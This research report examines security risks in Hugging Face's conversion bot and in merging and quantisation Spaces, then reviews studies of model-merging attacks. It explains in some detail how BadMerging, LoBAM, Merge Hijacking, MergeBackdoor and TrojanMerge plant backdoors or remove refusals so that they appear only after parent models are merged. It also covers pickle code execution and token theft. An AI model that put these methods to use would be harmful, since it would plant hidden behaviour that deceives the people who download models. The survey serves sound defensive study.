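Hugging Face kept the conversion service running. The bot's profile page, *Safetensors convertbot*, showed 44,538 contributions by May 2024, about 1,900 more than HiddenLayer had counted three months earlier. Hugging Face listed 51,307 by June 2026. According to the Space's file listing, *safetensors/convert*, the service was running in March 2026, and a Hugging Face employee had updated the conversion script about two months before.

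In the most important change to that script, Hugging Face had by March 2026 turned on the restricted loading mode that Dahlgren and colleagues had recommended three years earlier. In this mode, PyTorch rejects any pickle file that calls a function outside a short approved list, so HiddenLayer's malicious AlexNet should now fail at the first step. The date of the switch is unclear, so the service may have remained vulnerable for some time after February 2024.

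The 1% check remains, but it fails only if the new file is larger than the old one, so a converted file that had lost half its weights would pass. The script also reloads the saved file and compares every table with the version in memory, which would catch such a loss if it happened during saving. These checks can now find accidental errors because restricted loading prevents a model's code from removing them.

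Hugging Face was slower to fix the copy of the script that people download with the Safetensors library. *Free Hugs*, published by the security company Checkmarx some time after August 2024, found that this copy still loaded pickle files without restriction. The only protection was the confirmation prompt, which a user can skip by adding an option to the command. Checkmarx points out that an attacker could include that option in a model's installation instructions, and that many people would copy it without knowing what it does.

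Hugging Face has also made its software for serving language models stricter. According to the *text-generation-inference documentation*, the software stopped converting pickle files automatically from version 2.0, and users must now explicitly choose to trust the code. The documentation gives the security risk of PyTorch files as the reason and does not mention HiddenLayer.

Restricted loading blocks the route HiddenLayer used, but the program that loads strangers' files still holds the token it uses to open pull requests. HiddenLayer had argued that a service this important should not run untrusted code in the same application. A safer design would use one program without credentials to convert the file and another to send the result.

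How much this matters depends on how reliable PyTorch's restriction is. Checkmarx describes it as "severely limiting if not blocking exploitation", which leaves some doubt. Attackers have also reached credentials on Spaces by other means. The Stack's *Hugging Face left with split lip after someone punches way into Spaces* reports that Hugging Face discovered unauthorised access to Spaces secrets, where owners of Spaces keep tokens and passwords for their programs. No known evidence connects that break-in to SFconvertbot.

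## Which other merge and conversion services carry the same risk?

The conversion bot was an attractive target because four conditions came together in one service:

1. It parsed model files from strangers, which gave an attacker a way to run code.
2. It held a credential that could write to repositories, which gave that code something worth stealing.
3. It probably kept its state between users, so an attacker's changes could have affected later conversions.
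4. It produced output that people trusted, so owners might have accepted an altered file.

A merging service can meet the same conditions, since it also reads other people's models and publishes the result. Removing any one condition limits the damage, but the usual ways of removing one have gaps.

### Safer loading

A service could avoid pickle by accepting only Safetensors files. That would be reasonable for merging recent models, but a converter for older models has to read pickle. The usual compromise is PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which Hugging Face's converter now uses. Researchers have found at least two serious flaws in that mode.

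OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes the earlier flaw, which let a malicious model file run code on the computer that loaded it even with the restricted mode switched on. The entry, dated 18 April, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it. The person who reported it pointed out in the original advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, that PyTorch's own documentation treated this mode as safe.

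The makers of vLLM, a program for serving language models, had relied on that assurance when they switched on the restricted mode to fix an earlier vulnerability. Their fix did not work with any version of PyTorch before 2.6.0, according to *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, a copy of the vLLM advisory published by the security company Averlon.

The later flaw became public on 27 January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that a malicious file could corrupt memory while PyTorch loaded it in the restricted mode, possibly letting an attacker run code. A list of approved functions offers less protection here because the attacker exploits an error in the loader itself. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) links to PyTorch 2.10.0, presumably the release with the fix. How well restricted loading protects a hosted converter therefore depends on how promptly its operator updates PyTorch.

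Some merging tools have lacked even this protection. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-43849* (2025) describes a flaw in the merge function of Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI, a program for changing voices. The function loads two models from locations the user supplies, without restriction, so a malicious model can run code before merging starts. No patch was known when the entry appeared on 5 May 2025. The entry concerns a program that anyone can install and doesn't describe an attack on a hosted copy.

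### Narrower credentials

A stolen token is less useful if it expires within an hour or works on only one repository. An attacker who controls the service can still misuse the token while it is valid, but can't use it months later or on unrelated models.

Hugging Face made access tokens with narrower permissions the default around the time of the 2024 break-in at Spaces. Its *Space secrets leak disclosure* says only that the company suspected the intruder had reached some of the stored secrets, but OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024), which dates the incident to 31 May 2024, treats the exposure of tokens as a fact. Hugging Face didn't name the affected Spaces, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they included a merging or conversion service.

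The company revoked the tokens it found in those secrets and moved Spaces secrets into a key management service, a system for protecting encryption keys. It also abolished tokens belonging to whole organisations, which made it easier to trace who had done what. Its new default, the fine-grained token, lets users limit what a token can do. These changes help only if people choose narrow permissions, and even then a merging service needs at least permission to upload a model.

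### A fresh container for each job

Starting a new container for every merge or conversion would remove an attacker's changes, unless the attacker could escape the container or reach something that all the containers share. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz did both at Hugging Face, according to The Hacker News' *AI-as-a-Service Providers* (April 2024).

Wiz researchers first tested the Inference API, which runs models on Hugging Face's servers so that visitors can try them. They uploaded a private copy of GPT-2 with malicious code in its pickle file and sent it a prompt, which made the service load the model and run the code. Hugging Face's scanner could mark such a file as dangerous, but the researchers found that the platform would run it anyway.

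The code ran in a container on a cluster of machines shared with other customers' models. Amazon's cloud gives each machine a local address where programs can request that machine's credentials, and the container could reach it. With those credentials, the researchers listed everything running in the cluster and obtained secrets that could have led to other customers' private models. They recommended a network setting that stops containers from reaching the address.

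Wiz researchers also examined how Hugging Face builds Spaces. A running Space was well isolated, but the build step that assembles its software was not. Code running during that step could reach an internal store, shared by many customers, of container images (the packages from which Spaces start). The researchers found that they could have overwritten any image in the store. If the store held the image for a conversion Space, an attacker could have replaced the converter without submitting a model to it. Wiz recommended requiring authentication even for internal stores.

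Hugging Face said it had fixed all the issues related to the exploit and strengthened the separation between the areas where models run. It decided against banning pickle because so many people still used it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a real intrusion in July 2026 that began when the platform processed an uploaded dataset, and reports no evidence of tampering with public models or Spaces.

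### Acceptance by a person

The conversion bot's pull requests at least give a repository's owner a chance to test the new weights before accepting them.

Many other services write the finished model straight to the user's account without first giving the user a chance to test it. If the repository is public, others can download the model immediately. A safer design would keep the model private until the user had tested it. This delay would matter even more for a project that automatically chose parent models and published the merges, because nobody would have requested a particular model or be waiting to try it.

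### The MergeKit Space

Arcee AI presents its MergeKit Space as the easiest way to start merging. Copies of its code show how far the Space meets the four conditions, although the running version may differ.

Arcee AI's Space reads models that strangers have published, because a merge recipe can name other people's repositories as parents. Code in a pull request to the Space includes an option for reading pickle files when no graphics processor is available, so the program doesn't seem to be limited to Safetensors. No documented attack has run code on the Space through a malicious parent.

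Besides the token that a user enters, the Space has one for uploading models to the mergekit-community organisation. In a copy on Hugging Face, a comment tells whoever sets up the Space not to give this upload token the standard name, in case a merge script uses it by accident. This is a sensible precaution against mistakes, but it would do little against malicious code, which could look for the token under its other name if the merge process had access to it.

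Another copy of Arcee AI's program loads a scheduler and a function that deletes empty models from the community organisation. If that function uses the community token, the token can delete repositories as well as create them. Anyone who stole the token could then damage models from thousands of unrelated merges.

The scheduler also suggests that the main program keeps running between users. But the version in the pull request builds a separate command for each merge, so MergeKit itself probably restarts each time. The method HiddenLayer used on its replica would therefore probably not affect the next user, though malicious code might still alter files on disk that later merges use.

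The Space's output carries the user's name, and downloaders who trust the user may never learn that a hosted program produced the weights.

### GGUF and other conversion Spaces

GGUF My Repo is a Space that quantises a model and saves it in the GGUF format. An older version of its code, Hugging Face's *Create your own GGUF Quants, blazingly fast*, accepts a repository on the hub and publishes the result under the user's name. An undated page on a personal website, also titled *GGUF My Repo*, describes the Space as failing to build, so it may not always be available.

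According to its configuration file, Hugging Face's *GGUF My Repo* Space signs users in through OAuth, which gives a program specified permissions without the user pasting in a token. The Space asks for permission to read, write and manage repositories, but it only needs to create one new repository for each conversion. Permission limited to that repository would be much safer.

This design removes one weakness of the conversion bot, because no single official account publishes everyone's files. An attacker who took over the Space would instead have to collect permissions from individual users. The attacker could, for example, publish an attractive model containing malicious code and wait for people to convert it. If the converter loaded the file unsafely, the code would run while the converter held the victim's permissions. There is no published evidence that GGUF My Repo loads files unsafely.

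People can also run the program on their own computers instead of sharing it with strangers, but the instructions for doing so pass the user's saved Hugging Face token to the program. A malicious model would then run in the same environment as that token and perhaps the user's other files, so a separate token with narrow permissions would be safer.

Other Spaces work the same way. MLX Community's *MLX-my-repo* requires users to log in, converts a model for Apple's MLX machine learning software, and saves it to their account. *LLM-Compressor My Repo* also asks users to log in, then creates a compressed copy on their profile. An individual user runs that Space, so people who sign in have to trust someone they may know nothing about.

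No attacker is publicly known to have abused a hosted merging service. The strongest evidence that such services are at risk comes from demonstrations by HiddenLayer and Wiz, which involved converting and running models. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring, because an altered merge would look like any other file of weights and a successful attack might therefore leave few traces.

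### Dishonest operators

Most of these protections depend on the operator being honest. Without using a malicious pickle file, a dishonest operator of a merging Space could copy users' tokens, keep copies of their private parent models, or add a backdoor to the merged model before uploading it. Safe loading and fresh containers wouldn't help, because the operator controls both.

Reading the Space's code helps only if the owner doesn't change it afterwards. Users can protect themselves better by running their own copy, or by giving the service a token that works only on one empty repository. Such a token limits theft but doesn't stop the operator from altering the weights.

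Researchers have paid more attention to dishonest contributors than to dishonest merge services. The "merger" in *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) is an attacker who contributes a parent model. The paper assumes that a trusted third party combines the models and lets contributors query the merged model without seeing its weights.

The victim in these experiments is another contributor, whose model memorised personal data and was then trained to refuse questions about it. The attacker contributes a model that contains none of this data but is trained to start answering such questions. Language models tend to continue an answer once they have begun it, so the merged model can start answering as the attacker's model does, then supply the data that the victim's model memorised. The attacker then asks the merged model for a named person's details.

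Lu and colleagues presented the work at EMNLP 2025, a major language-processing conference. In the preprint's main experiment, they trained a version of LLaMA-2-13B on 200 names and email addresses from a public collection of Enron emails, then gave it safety training. The model output none of the addresses before the merge, but the merged model reproduced 76% of them exactly, even though the attacker's model had a merging coefficient of only 0.2.

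That number may not hold for real models, because the researchers deliberately made the victim model memorise the addresses, and a real model may have memorised far less of its training data. The rate was also exactly 76% for all five victim models under the same merging and safety training methods, which suggests that something in the test capped it. On a second dataset of invented personal details, the same methods produced rates between 12.5% and 88.5%.

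The main results compare each victim model before the merge with the merged model, so they don't show how much of the leak would have come from merging with an ordinary model. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which careless merging weakened safety training.

The attack also depends on the malicious model's share of the merge, which the attacker can't control. If the share is too small, the merged model still refuses, and if it is too large, the merged model retains less of what the victim model memorized and makes up answers. In tests on a Qwen model, raising the share from 20% to 30% reduced exact matches for Bitcoin addresses from 33.5% to 2%.

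The researchers' results only partly support their claim that whoever runs the merge could not detect the attack by testing the merged model's skills. When the attacker started from a coding model, the merged model scored 20.1 on a programming test, compared with 23.8 for the original. But when the attacker started from WizardLM, a general model, the score on the same test fell from 36.6 to 6.1, a drop that anyone who ran the test would have noticed.

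A related attack had smaller effects. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (Zhenyuan, 2025) reports that merging in a malicious model increased leakage of personal information by 3.9% on average. It also increased leakage about whether a particular record was in the training data by 17.4%.

For public hubs, this threat matters mainly when one parent model is private, because an attacker can already download a public model and try to extract its data without a merge. A company that merges its private model with a stranger's, then publishes the result or lets outsiders query it, could expose data that its original model refused to output.

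## Does a backdoor in one parent survive merging?

An ordinary backdoor usually does not survive merging. Even one that works every time in the parent can fail almost every time in the merged model. But an attacker who expects a merge can design a backdoor to survive it, and in laboratory tests such backdoors usually succeeded on more than 90% of triggered inputs.

### Dilution

The backdoor is part of the malicious parent's task vector, so it shrinks when a merge multiplies that vector by a coefficient below 1.

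Suppose a trigger has to shift the model's internal representation of an input by 0.6 in some direction before the model gives the attacker's answer. In the malicious parent, the trigger causes a shift of 1.0, so the backdoor works easily. Merging that parent with a coefficient of 0.5 reduces the shift to about 0.5, and a coefficient of 0.3 reduces it to about 0.3. Both are below 0.6, so the merged model answers normally. The other parents don't make up the difference, because nobody trained them to react to the trigger.

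The same multiplication weakens the parents' useful skills, but the model they were fine-tuned from usually has some of those skills already, while it has no ordinary backdoor. Zhang and colleagues worked with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to written descriptions. In one of their tests, CLIP averaged 59.1% accuracy on six tasks before any fine-tuning, and a merge of six fine-tuned versions averaged 76.5%.

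In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues merged six parents. One had a backdoor, and the other five were clean classifiers for cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. They tested four existing attacks with two choices of malicious parent and five merging methods. The attacks succeeded at least 89% of the time in the malicious parent alone. After merging, 35 of the 40 success rates were below 10%. Zhang and colleagues write in the introduction that all of them were below 20%, but the strongest attack reached 28.3% with one merging method.

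The drop was even sharper in Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) backdoored it with BadNets, a simple attack that trains a model on examples containing a fixed trigger. The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs in the parent, but on none after the parent was merged with two clean models, with all four merging methods they used.

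### Merging as a cure

If merging removes backdoors, people could use it to clean a model they don't trust. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed averaging a suspect model with others that do the same job. This requires no training data and no knowledge of the trigger.

Their main tests used BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. They made five versions with different backdoors, which succeeded 95.0% of the time on average. Averaging each version with a single clean model left success rates between 35% and 66%. Averaging all five with the clean model reduced each backdoored model's share to one sixth, and the average success rate fell to 23.1%. This merged model's accuracy on normal reviews was 92.9%, slightly higher than that of the backdoored models before merging.

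Even 23.1% overstates the backdoors' remaining effect, because the clean model scored 18.4% on the same test. The clean model misjudges some reviews even though it has no backdoor, and some of the triggers involve rewording the review.

Merging weakened the backdoors even without a clean model. A merge of only the five backdoored models had an average attack success rate of about 26%, compared with about 51% when each was paired with one clean model. Each model diluted the backdoors of the other four. This depends on the backdoors being different, since averaging five copies of the same one would leave it at full strength.

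Arora and colleagues also tested larger language models. One model had a backdoor that made it classify text as positive when the text contained a trigger phrase. Merging cut the backdoor's success rate from 92% to 18%, close to the 15% of a clean model. Another model, from a public competition on detecting backdoors, produced a malicious piece of text when triggered. Merging cut that backdoor's success rate from 98.5% to 2%.

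The method did not always work well. When the clean partner was trained on a different set of film reviews, one backdoor still succeeded 99.5% of the time. With a partner trained on Amazon product reviews, another backdoor's success rate fell to 23.9%. Both merges gave the two models equal weight, so the coefficient alone does not determine the outcome. The single threshold of 0.6 in the example above is a simplification, because the shift a backdoor needs depends on the trigger and the other parents. Merging with three clean models from different sources, instead of one, reduced the 99.5% success rate to 13.1%.

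Training time also mattered. When a backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data was merged with a clean model trained for three, the backdoor still succeeded 67.3% of the time. The longer training probably made the malicious parent's changes larger, and an attacker can easily train for longer.

A bigger limitation is that the attackers in these tests had not planned for a merge. Arora and colleagues mostly used standard attacks that poison the training data. Their results are good evidence that merging weakens such backdoors, but someone with a suspect model from a hub can't know whether its maker used a standard attack.

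### A trigger that works at any coefficient

Zhang and colleagues designed BadMerging for an attacker who uploads one parent and doesn't know the other parents, the merging method or the coefficients. The attacker does know the base model, which is usually public, and has ordinary training data for the task the malicious parent is advertised for.

The method relies on how the merged model's representation of a triggered image changes as the malicious parent's coefficient rises from 0 to 1. CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map, and chooses the class whose description is nearest. At 0, the merged model contains nothing from the attacker, so the image's position depends on its content. As the coefficient rises, the image moves fairly smoothly toward the attacker's chosen class, which it reaches at 1. An ordinary backdoor fails at 0.3 because the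 image has moved only part of the way.

In BadMerging, the attacker designs a small patch, covering about 1% of the image, that already makes the public base model predict the attacker's chosen class, then trains the malicious parent to respond to the same patch. Since both models assign the patched image to that class, a merge of the two usually will as well at intermediate coefficients. Some images would still be classified differently at those coefficients because the boundaries between classes are curved, so the training includes blends of the image's feature-space positions in the two models.

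Each part of the attack was weak without the other. The specially designed patch succeeded 11% to 52% of the time when the attacker's parent was trained normally, and backdoor training without that patch succeeded 0.4% to 22% of the time. Together, they succeeded 96.7% to almost 100% of the time across the same five merging methods.

A further test shows that much of this success comes from the base model. Zhang and colleagues merged only the five benign parents and tried the patch on the task that the missing sixth parent would have covered. The patch still succeeded about 96% of the time. Adding a benign sixth parent would have largely fixed this weakness, lowering the rate to 18% with task arithmetic. The malicious parent preserves the weakness while improving the merged model's accuracy on normal images.

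*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) similarly identifies access to the base model's weights as the root cause. Keeping the merging recipe secret is therefore a poor defence, since the attacker doesn't need it.

BadMerging can also affect tasks that other parents supply, which Zhang and colleagues call an off-task attack. The attacker needs the target class's name and a few example images (five in these tests). A malicious parent trained to recognise everyday objects could make the merged model label other traffic signs as stop signs, even though a clean parent supplied the traffic sign task. This worked 92.9% to 99.1% of the time, depending on the merging method. Success rates were lower when the target was a specific car model, with a low of 86.8% in the main comparisons, probably because many car classes look alike and have similar names.

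Normal accuracy did not reveal the backdoor, since merged models with and without it differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in the main tests. Adding more clean parents reduced the attack's success rate only a little, from 100% with two parents in total to 92.5% with eight. The success rate was about 8 to 10 points lower on a larger version of CLIP.

### Amplifying the backdoor

An attacker can also overcome dilution by making the backdoor stronger. If the malicious parent in the worked example supplied a shift of 2.0 instead of 1.0, a coefficient of 0.3 would leave the 0.6 needed.

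*LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who have only enough computing power for LoRA fine-tuning. As in *BadMerging*, the attacker uploads one parent without knowing the others or how someone will merge them. LoRA changes a model much less than full fine-tuning does. In one comparison, full fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of 129 from the base model, while LoRA moved them between 4 and 8. When BadMerging targeted the attacker's own task, its success rate fell accordingly, from 98.6% with full fine-tuning to between 47% and 59% with LoRA.

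Multiplying the whole malicious task vector doesn't solve this. Once Yin and colleagues had more than doubled the weights, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. LoBAM instead trains two versions of the parent, one with the backdoor and one without, and amplifies only the difference between them, which is roughly the backdoor alone.

On a large version of CLIP, LoBAM succeeded at least 94.9% of the time with simple averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. BadMerging, also limited to LoRA, succeeded between 32% and 66% of the time, and two attacks not designed for merging stayed below 4%. LoBAM was weaker against AdaMerging, which uses unlabelled data to adjust the merging coefficients layer by layer, but still succeeded between 71% and 90% of the time.

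Yin and colleagues report these success rates without the merged models' accuracy on normal images, so their results don't show how much amplification lowers accuracy. Yuan and colleagues measured that loss when they adapted LoBAM to Llama-3-8B to compare it with their own attack. The table gives their results for models merged with task arithmetic, on the attacker's own task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

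| Attack | Success after merging | Normal accuracy of the parent alone | Normal accuracy after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.8% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 0% | 77.2% | 68.2% |
| BadMerging | 0% | 54.6% | 67.0% |
| LoBAM, weaker setting | 0.4% | 6.0% | 54.6% |
| LoBAM, stronger setting | 100% | 0% | 50.6% |
| Merge Hijacking | 100% | 80.8% | 74.4% |

LoBAM's stronger setting produced a perfect backdoor, but the merged model's accuracy was only 50.6%, about the same as flipping a coin. The parent alone scored 0%, which suggests that it had stopped giving valid answers. Anyone who tried this parent before merging would have rejected it.

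The trade-off was less severe on other language models. On Mistral-7B, LoBAM's weaker setting succeeded about 87% of the time, and the merged model's accuracy on the attacker's own task was 65.8%, compared with 77.6% without an attack. Researchers presenting a rival method also ran these tests, on a kind of model that Yin and colleagues had not designed LoBAM for.

BadMerging's 0% in the table is even less informative, because the backdoor didn't work in the parent before merging either. Yuan and colleagues left out the trigger-design step, which Zhang and colleagues had found essential. This test therefore cannot show whether BadMerging would survive a merge of language models.

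### Merge Hijacking

Yuan and colleagues give their attacker the same limits as in the image attacks. The attacker knows the base model, uploads one parent and has no control over the rest of the merge. The attacker wants the merged model to produce a fixed output whenever the trigger appears, whatever the task.

Like LoBAM, Merge Hijacking isolates the backdoor by comparing models trained with and without it, then amplifies the difference. To make the result less damaging, the attacker trains the backdoor on several text tasks at once, so that it depends less on any one of them, and removes a share of the smaller weight changes, which are mostly noise. The attacker then trains the model on the task it will be advertised for. In the main test, this restored the parent's accuracy to 80.8%, the same as a clean model's, so testing the parent on that task would not expose the backdoor.

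The merged models combined the malicious parent with two benign ones, one for answering questions and one for detecting hate speech. On Llama-3-8B, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time with task arithmetic and between 91.8% and 96.8% with the three other merging methods, including DARE. It worked about equally well on all three tasks. Success rates on Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B ranged from 89.2% to 100%.

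Normal accuracy on Llama-3-8B fell by at most 3.4 points on the attacker's task and changed by little more than one point on the other two tasks. A user would probably not notice this, because merging without an attack had already lowered the models' accuracy by 1 to 6 points.

Dilution can still weaken Merge Hijacking. The backdoor rarely worked when the malicious parent had a very small share of the merge, but a share of 0.2 was enough for a high success rate. When the amplification was raised by half, the backdoor still succeeded every time, but accuracy on the question task fell from 84.8% to 69.8%.

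### How far the language-model results reach

People on Hugging Face often merge models with seven or eight billion weights, so the size of the models is not a serious objection to these results. The behavior the researchers chose for the backdoor matters more.

In the main tests, the backdoor only had to make the model output one fixed word. This is easy to train and to count, but of little use to most attackers. The success rate fell as the required output got longer. In a more realistic test, the trigger was meant to reverse the model's answer, for example from hateful to not hateful, and it did so about 96% of the time. A backdoor like that could let abusive posts past a moderation system.

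*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes Merge Hijacking as an attack on natural-language classification, and BadMerging and LoBAM as attacks on image classification. Yuan and colleagues went beyond classification by merging a malicious parent trained on school mathematics with a public coding model. The fixed output appeared in 97.4% of the mathematics problems and 93.0% of the programming problems that contained the trigger. But none of the three attacks uses a trigger to make a merged chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. That would probably be harder, because the model would have to write a long, coherent answer to a request the attacker has not seen.

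The clean parents may also have made the main tests too easy for the backdoor. Yuan and colleagues trained each of them with LoRA on only 500 examples, so their task vectors were probably small and interfered little with the backdoor. When they used two published mathematics models instead, one of them from Nvidia, the success rate fell to 81.2% on the sentence task and 76.8% on mathematics problems. These rates are still high, and they are the most relevant ones for public hubs.

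The paper appears to contain errors. The six success rates reported for a test with two malicious parents are identical to accuracy scores from an unrelated experiment, so they were probably copied by mistake. With one merging method, Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B also have identical results on all three tasks. Neither problem affects the main Llama-3-8B results, but an independent replication would be valuable.

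The image results have fewer such problems, since Zhang and colleagues tested many tasks and merging methods, and Yin and colleagues reproduced BadMerging's success with full fine-tuning. But these results come from classifiers built on CLIP, which are quite different from the language models that make up most merges on Hugging Face. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work for text generation but leave this to future work.

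### A bad parent without an attacker

Dilution also weakens safety training. Suppose a model needs a shift of 0.6 to refuse a harmful request, and its safety training supplies 1.0. Merging it at a coefficient of 0.5 with a model that had no such training leaves a shift of only 0.5, so the merged model may comply. This can happen without a trigger or malicious intent, and it affects everyone who uses the merged model.

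Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that a poorly aligned parent, one that readily gives harmful answers, can make the merged model less safe even when the other parents are well aligned. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) attributes such losses of safety to interference between the parents' weights, which can weaken the constraints that safety training put in place.

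A simple case is a merge between a chat model and its own base, which has had no safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, varying the base model's share from 10% to 90%. As that share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, fell and then levelled off near the base model's own score, between about 43% and 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, with Qwen's staying between 60% and 62%, so merging had weakened the effect of the chat models' safety training without adding dangerous knowledge.

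Such losses can be hard to spot. *AlignMerge* (2025) tested simple merges on harmful prompts and on prompts with both harmful and legitimate uses. It found a small number of failures. These were often answers that a toxicity classifier scored as acceptable but that had drifted from the safest parent's answers.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that merging a chat model with its base creates no new risk for the public, because anyone can already download the base model, which sets a minimum level of safety. This is reasonable when considering people who want a harmful model, but less reassuring for someone who downloads the merged model expecting it to be as safe as the chat model. The argument also doesn't cover a parent that is more harmful than its base, such as the toxic version of GPT-2 that Ilharco and colleagues made by fine-tuning.

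## Can a model pass its tests and turn harmful after merging or quantisation?

This has happened at least in the laboratory, where researchers have built models that behaved well when tested alone but badly after someone merged or quantised them. These models are harder to detect than parent models with a working backdoor, because the harmful behaviour is weak or absent until the weights change.

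### Why safety can disappear in an average

Suppose a model has a single weight and behaves safely whenever that weight is at least 0.5 away from zero. The base model has a weight of 0 and is unsafe. One person trains it to −1 and another trains it to +1, and both versions pass every safety test. Merging them by averaging returns the weight to 0, so the merged model fails.

The tests covered −1 and +1 but not the values in between, where the merged model ended up. If the model were instead safe whenever its weight was above 0.5, merging two safe models would be harmless, because the average of two numbers above 0.5 is also above 0.5. Mathematicians call a region with this property convex. Nothing guarantees that the safe settings of a network with billions of weights form a convex region.

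Ordinary merges seldom produce models this harmful, because fine-tuned versions of the same base model usually stay close to each other. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* includes three merges of unaltered chat models, and each merged model's rate of harmful answers was at most 1.2 percentage points higher than its worse parent's. An attacker therefore has to create the problem deliberately.

How practical this is depends largely on how many parent models the attacker must control. Suppose someone merges two models picked at random from 50 suitable ones. Any particular model has a 1 in 25 chance of being picked, but two particular models have only a 1 in 1,225 chance of both being picked. People don't choose at random, and an attacker could improve the odds by publishing two models that complement each other, or a merge recipe that names both. Even so, an attack that needs only one parent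 threatens far more merges than one that needs two.

### Several altered parents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented the first of these attacks at the USENIX Security conference. In *From Purity to Peril*, they showed that merging several models, none with a working backdoor, can produce a model that has one. In their slides, they compare the original models to "mentos and coke", which are harmless until combined.

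In their attack, MergeBackdoor, the attacker trains the malicious parents together, repeatedly merging them into a trial model along the way. Each parent learns to give the correct answer when the trigger appears, while the trial model learns to give the attacker's answer. In the one-weight example, this would be like deliberately choosing −1 and +1 because their average is 0.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers, BERT, and 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, using six image datasets and six text datasets. Before merging, triggered inputs produced the attacker's answer about as often as random guessing would, which is 10% of the time for a task with ten equally likely classes. After merging, they produced it close to 100% of the time. Accuracy on normal inputs was comparable to that of ordinary models both before and after the merge.

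The backdoor appeared after merging with simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. For the image classifiers and BERT, it kept working across different merge settings as long as the merged model performed normally. The person merging is therefore unlikely to disable it by accident and still get a useful model.

Chen and colleagues object that the attack assumes control of all the parent models, which is unrealistic on a public hub. This slightly overstates the requirement, since Wang and colleagues' instructions for repeating their experiments include merges that add clean models to the altered ones. But the attacker still has to get at least two altered models into the same merge.

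According to Chen and colleagues, MergeBackdoor, BadMerging and Merge Hijacking mainly make models misclassify inputs or produce fixed outputs. Two attacks from 2026 instead make merged chat models comply with harmful requests.

### Two altered parents and no trigger

TrojanMerge, the attack in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (April 2026), alters both models before they are merged. The merged model answers harmful requests from any user, without a trigger.

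The attacker first calculates a change to the weights that would make the model stop refusing, by comparing how it processes safe and unsafe requests. The attacker then splits this change between the two parents. For example, to raise one weight by 0.3 in the merged model, the attacker can add 1.0 to it in one parent and subtract 0.4 in the other, because the average of the two changes is 0.3.

Many other splits give the same average, so the attacker can choose one that does little damage to each parent. TrojanMerge looks for changes that alter the strength of a layer's response to a harmful request but not its direction, which should keep each parent refusing. It also tries to preserve each parent's other abilities.

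The researchers altered a chat model and another instruction-tuned model from each of three families, then gave them 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench. The table shows the share of prompts that produced harmful answers.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent, original | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| First parent, altered | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Second parent, original | 8.1% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
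| Second parent, altered | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Merge of the originals | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Merge of the altered parents | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

Promptfoo's database repeats the paper's increase from 1.9% to 85.4%, which compares two model families. The 1.9% is for Llama 2 and the 85.4% is for Mistral, where a merge of the original models already gave harmful answers to 24.0% of prompts. The largest increase within one family was 77.9 percentage points, for Llama 3.

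Three of the six altered parents were more harmful than the originals by over 20 points, although the paper describes the differences as minimal and gives a Mistral model as its example. Anyone who compared the altered Llama 2 models with the originals would have noticed the change. A reviewer who looked only at the absolute rate might have missed it, because 26% is hardly higher than the rate for an unaltered Mistral model.

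The altered parents also did worse on general knowledge, scoring between 5.3 and 16.0 points lower than the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Mistral's first parent passed the safety comparison easily but fell from 64.1% to 48.1% on MMLU. Llama 3's second parent was the best disguised, becoming only 1.2 points more harmful and losing 5.3 points on MMLU.

The success rates after merging are probably higher than a real attacker could expect. Where the paper doesn't specify the merge settings, its results come from whichever combination tried produced the most harmful answers. An attacker who uploads models for strangers to merge cannot choose the settings.

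The attack's effect depends on the scaling factor, which multiplies the weighted average of the two task vectors. At 1.0, with equal weights, the merge is a simple average. The attack had little effect at 0.4 or below, where Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 20.0% of prompts, and became much stronger at around 0.6.

This weakness protects fewer merges than it might seem to. With two equally weighted parents, each parent's merging coefficient is half the scaling factor, so the coefficients of 0.3 and 0.4 that other researchers have used or recommended for task arithmetic correspond to scaling factors of 0.6 and 0.8. Both are in the range where the attack works.

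Merging the parents in unequal shares disrupted the attack more. On Mistral, the harmful response rate was 84.8% when the parents' shares were 60% and 40%, but 46.9% when they were 90% and 10%. With such unequal shares, the parents' two changes no longer combine into the one the attacker calculated. In the worked example, the weight would rise by 0.86 instead of 0.3. The merged model also resembles the parent with the larger share, which the attacker designed to look safe.

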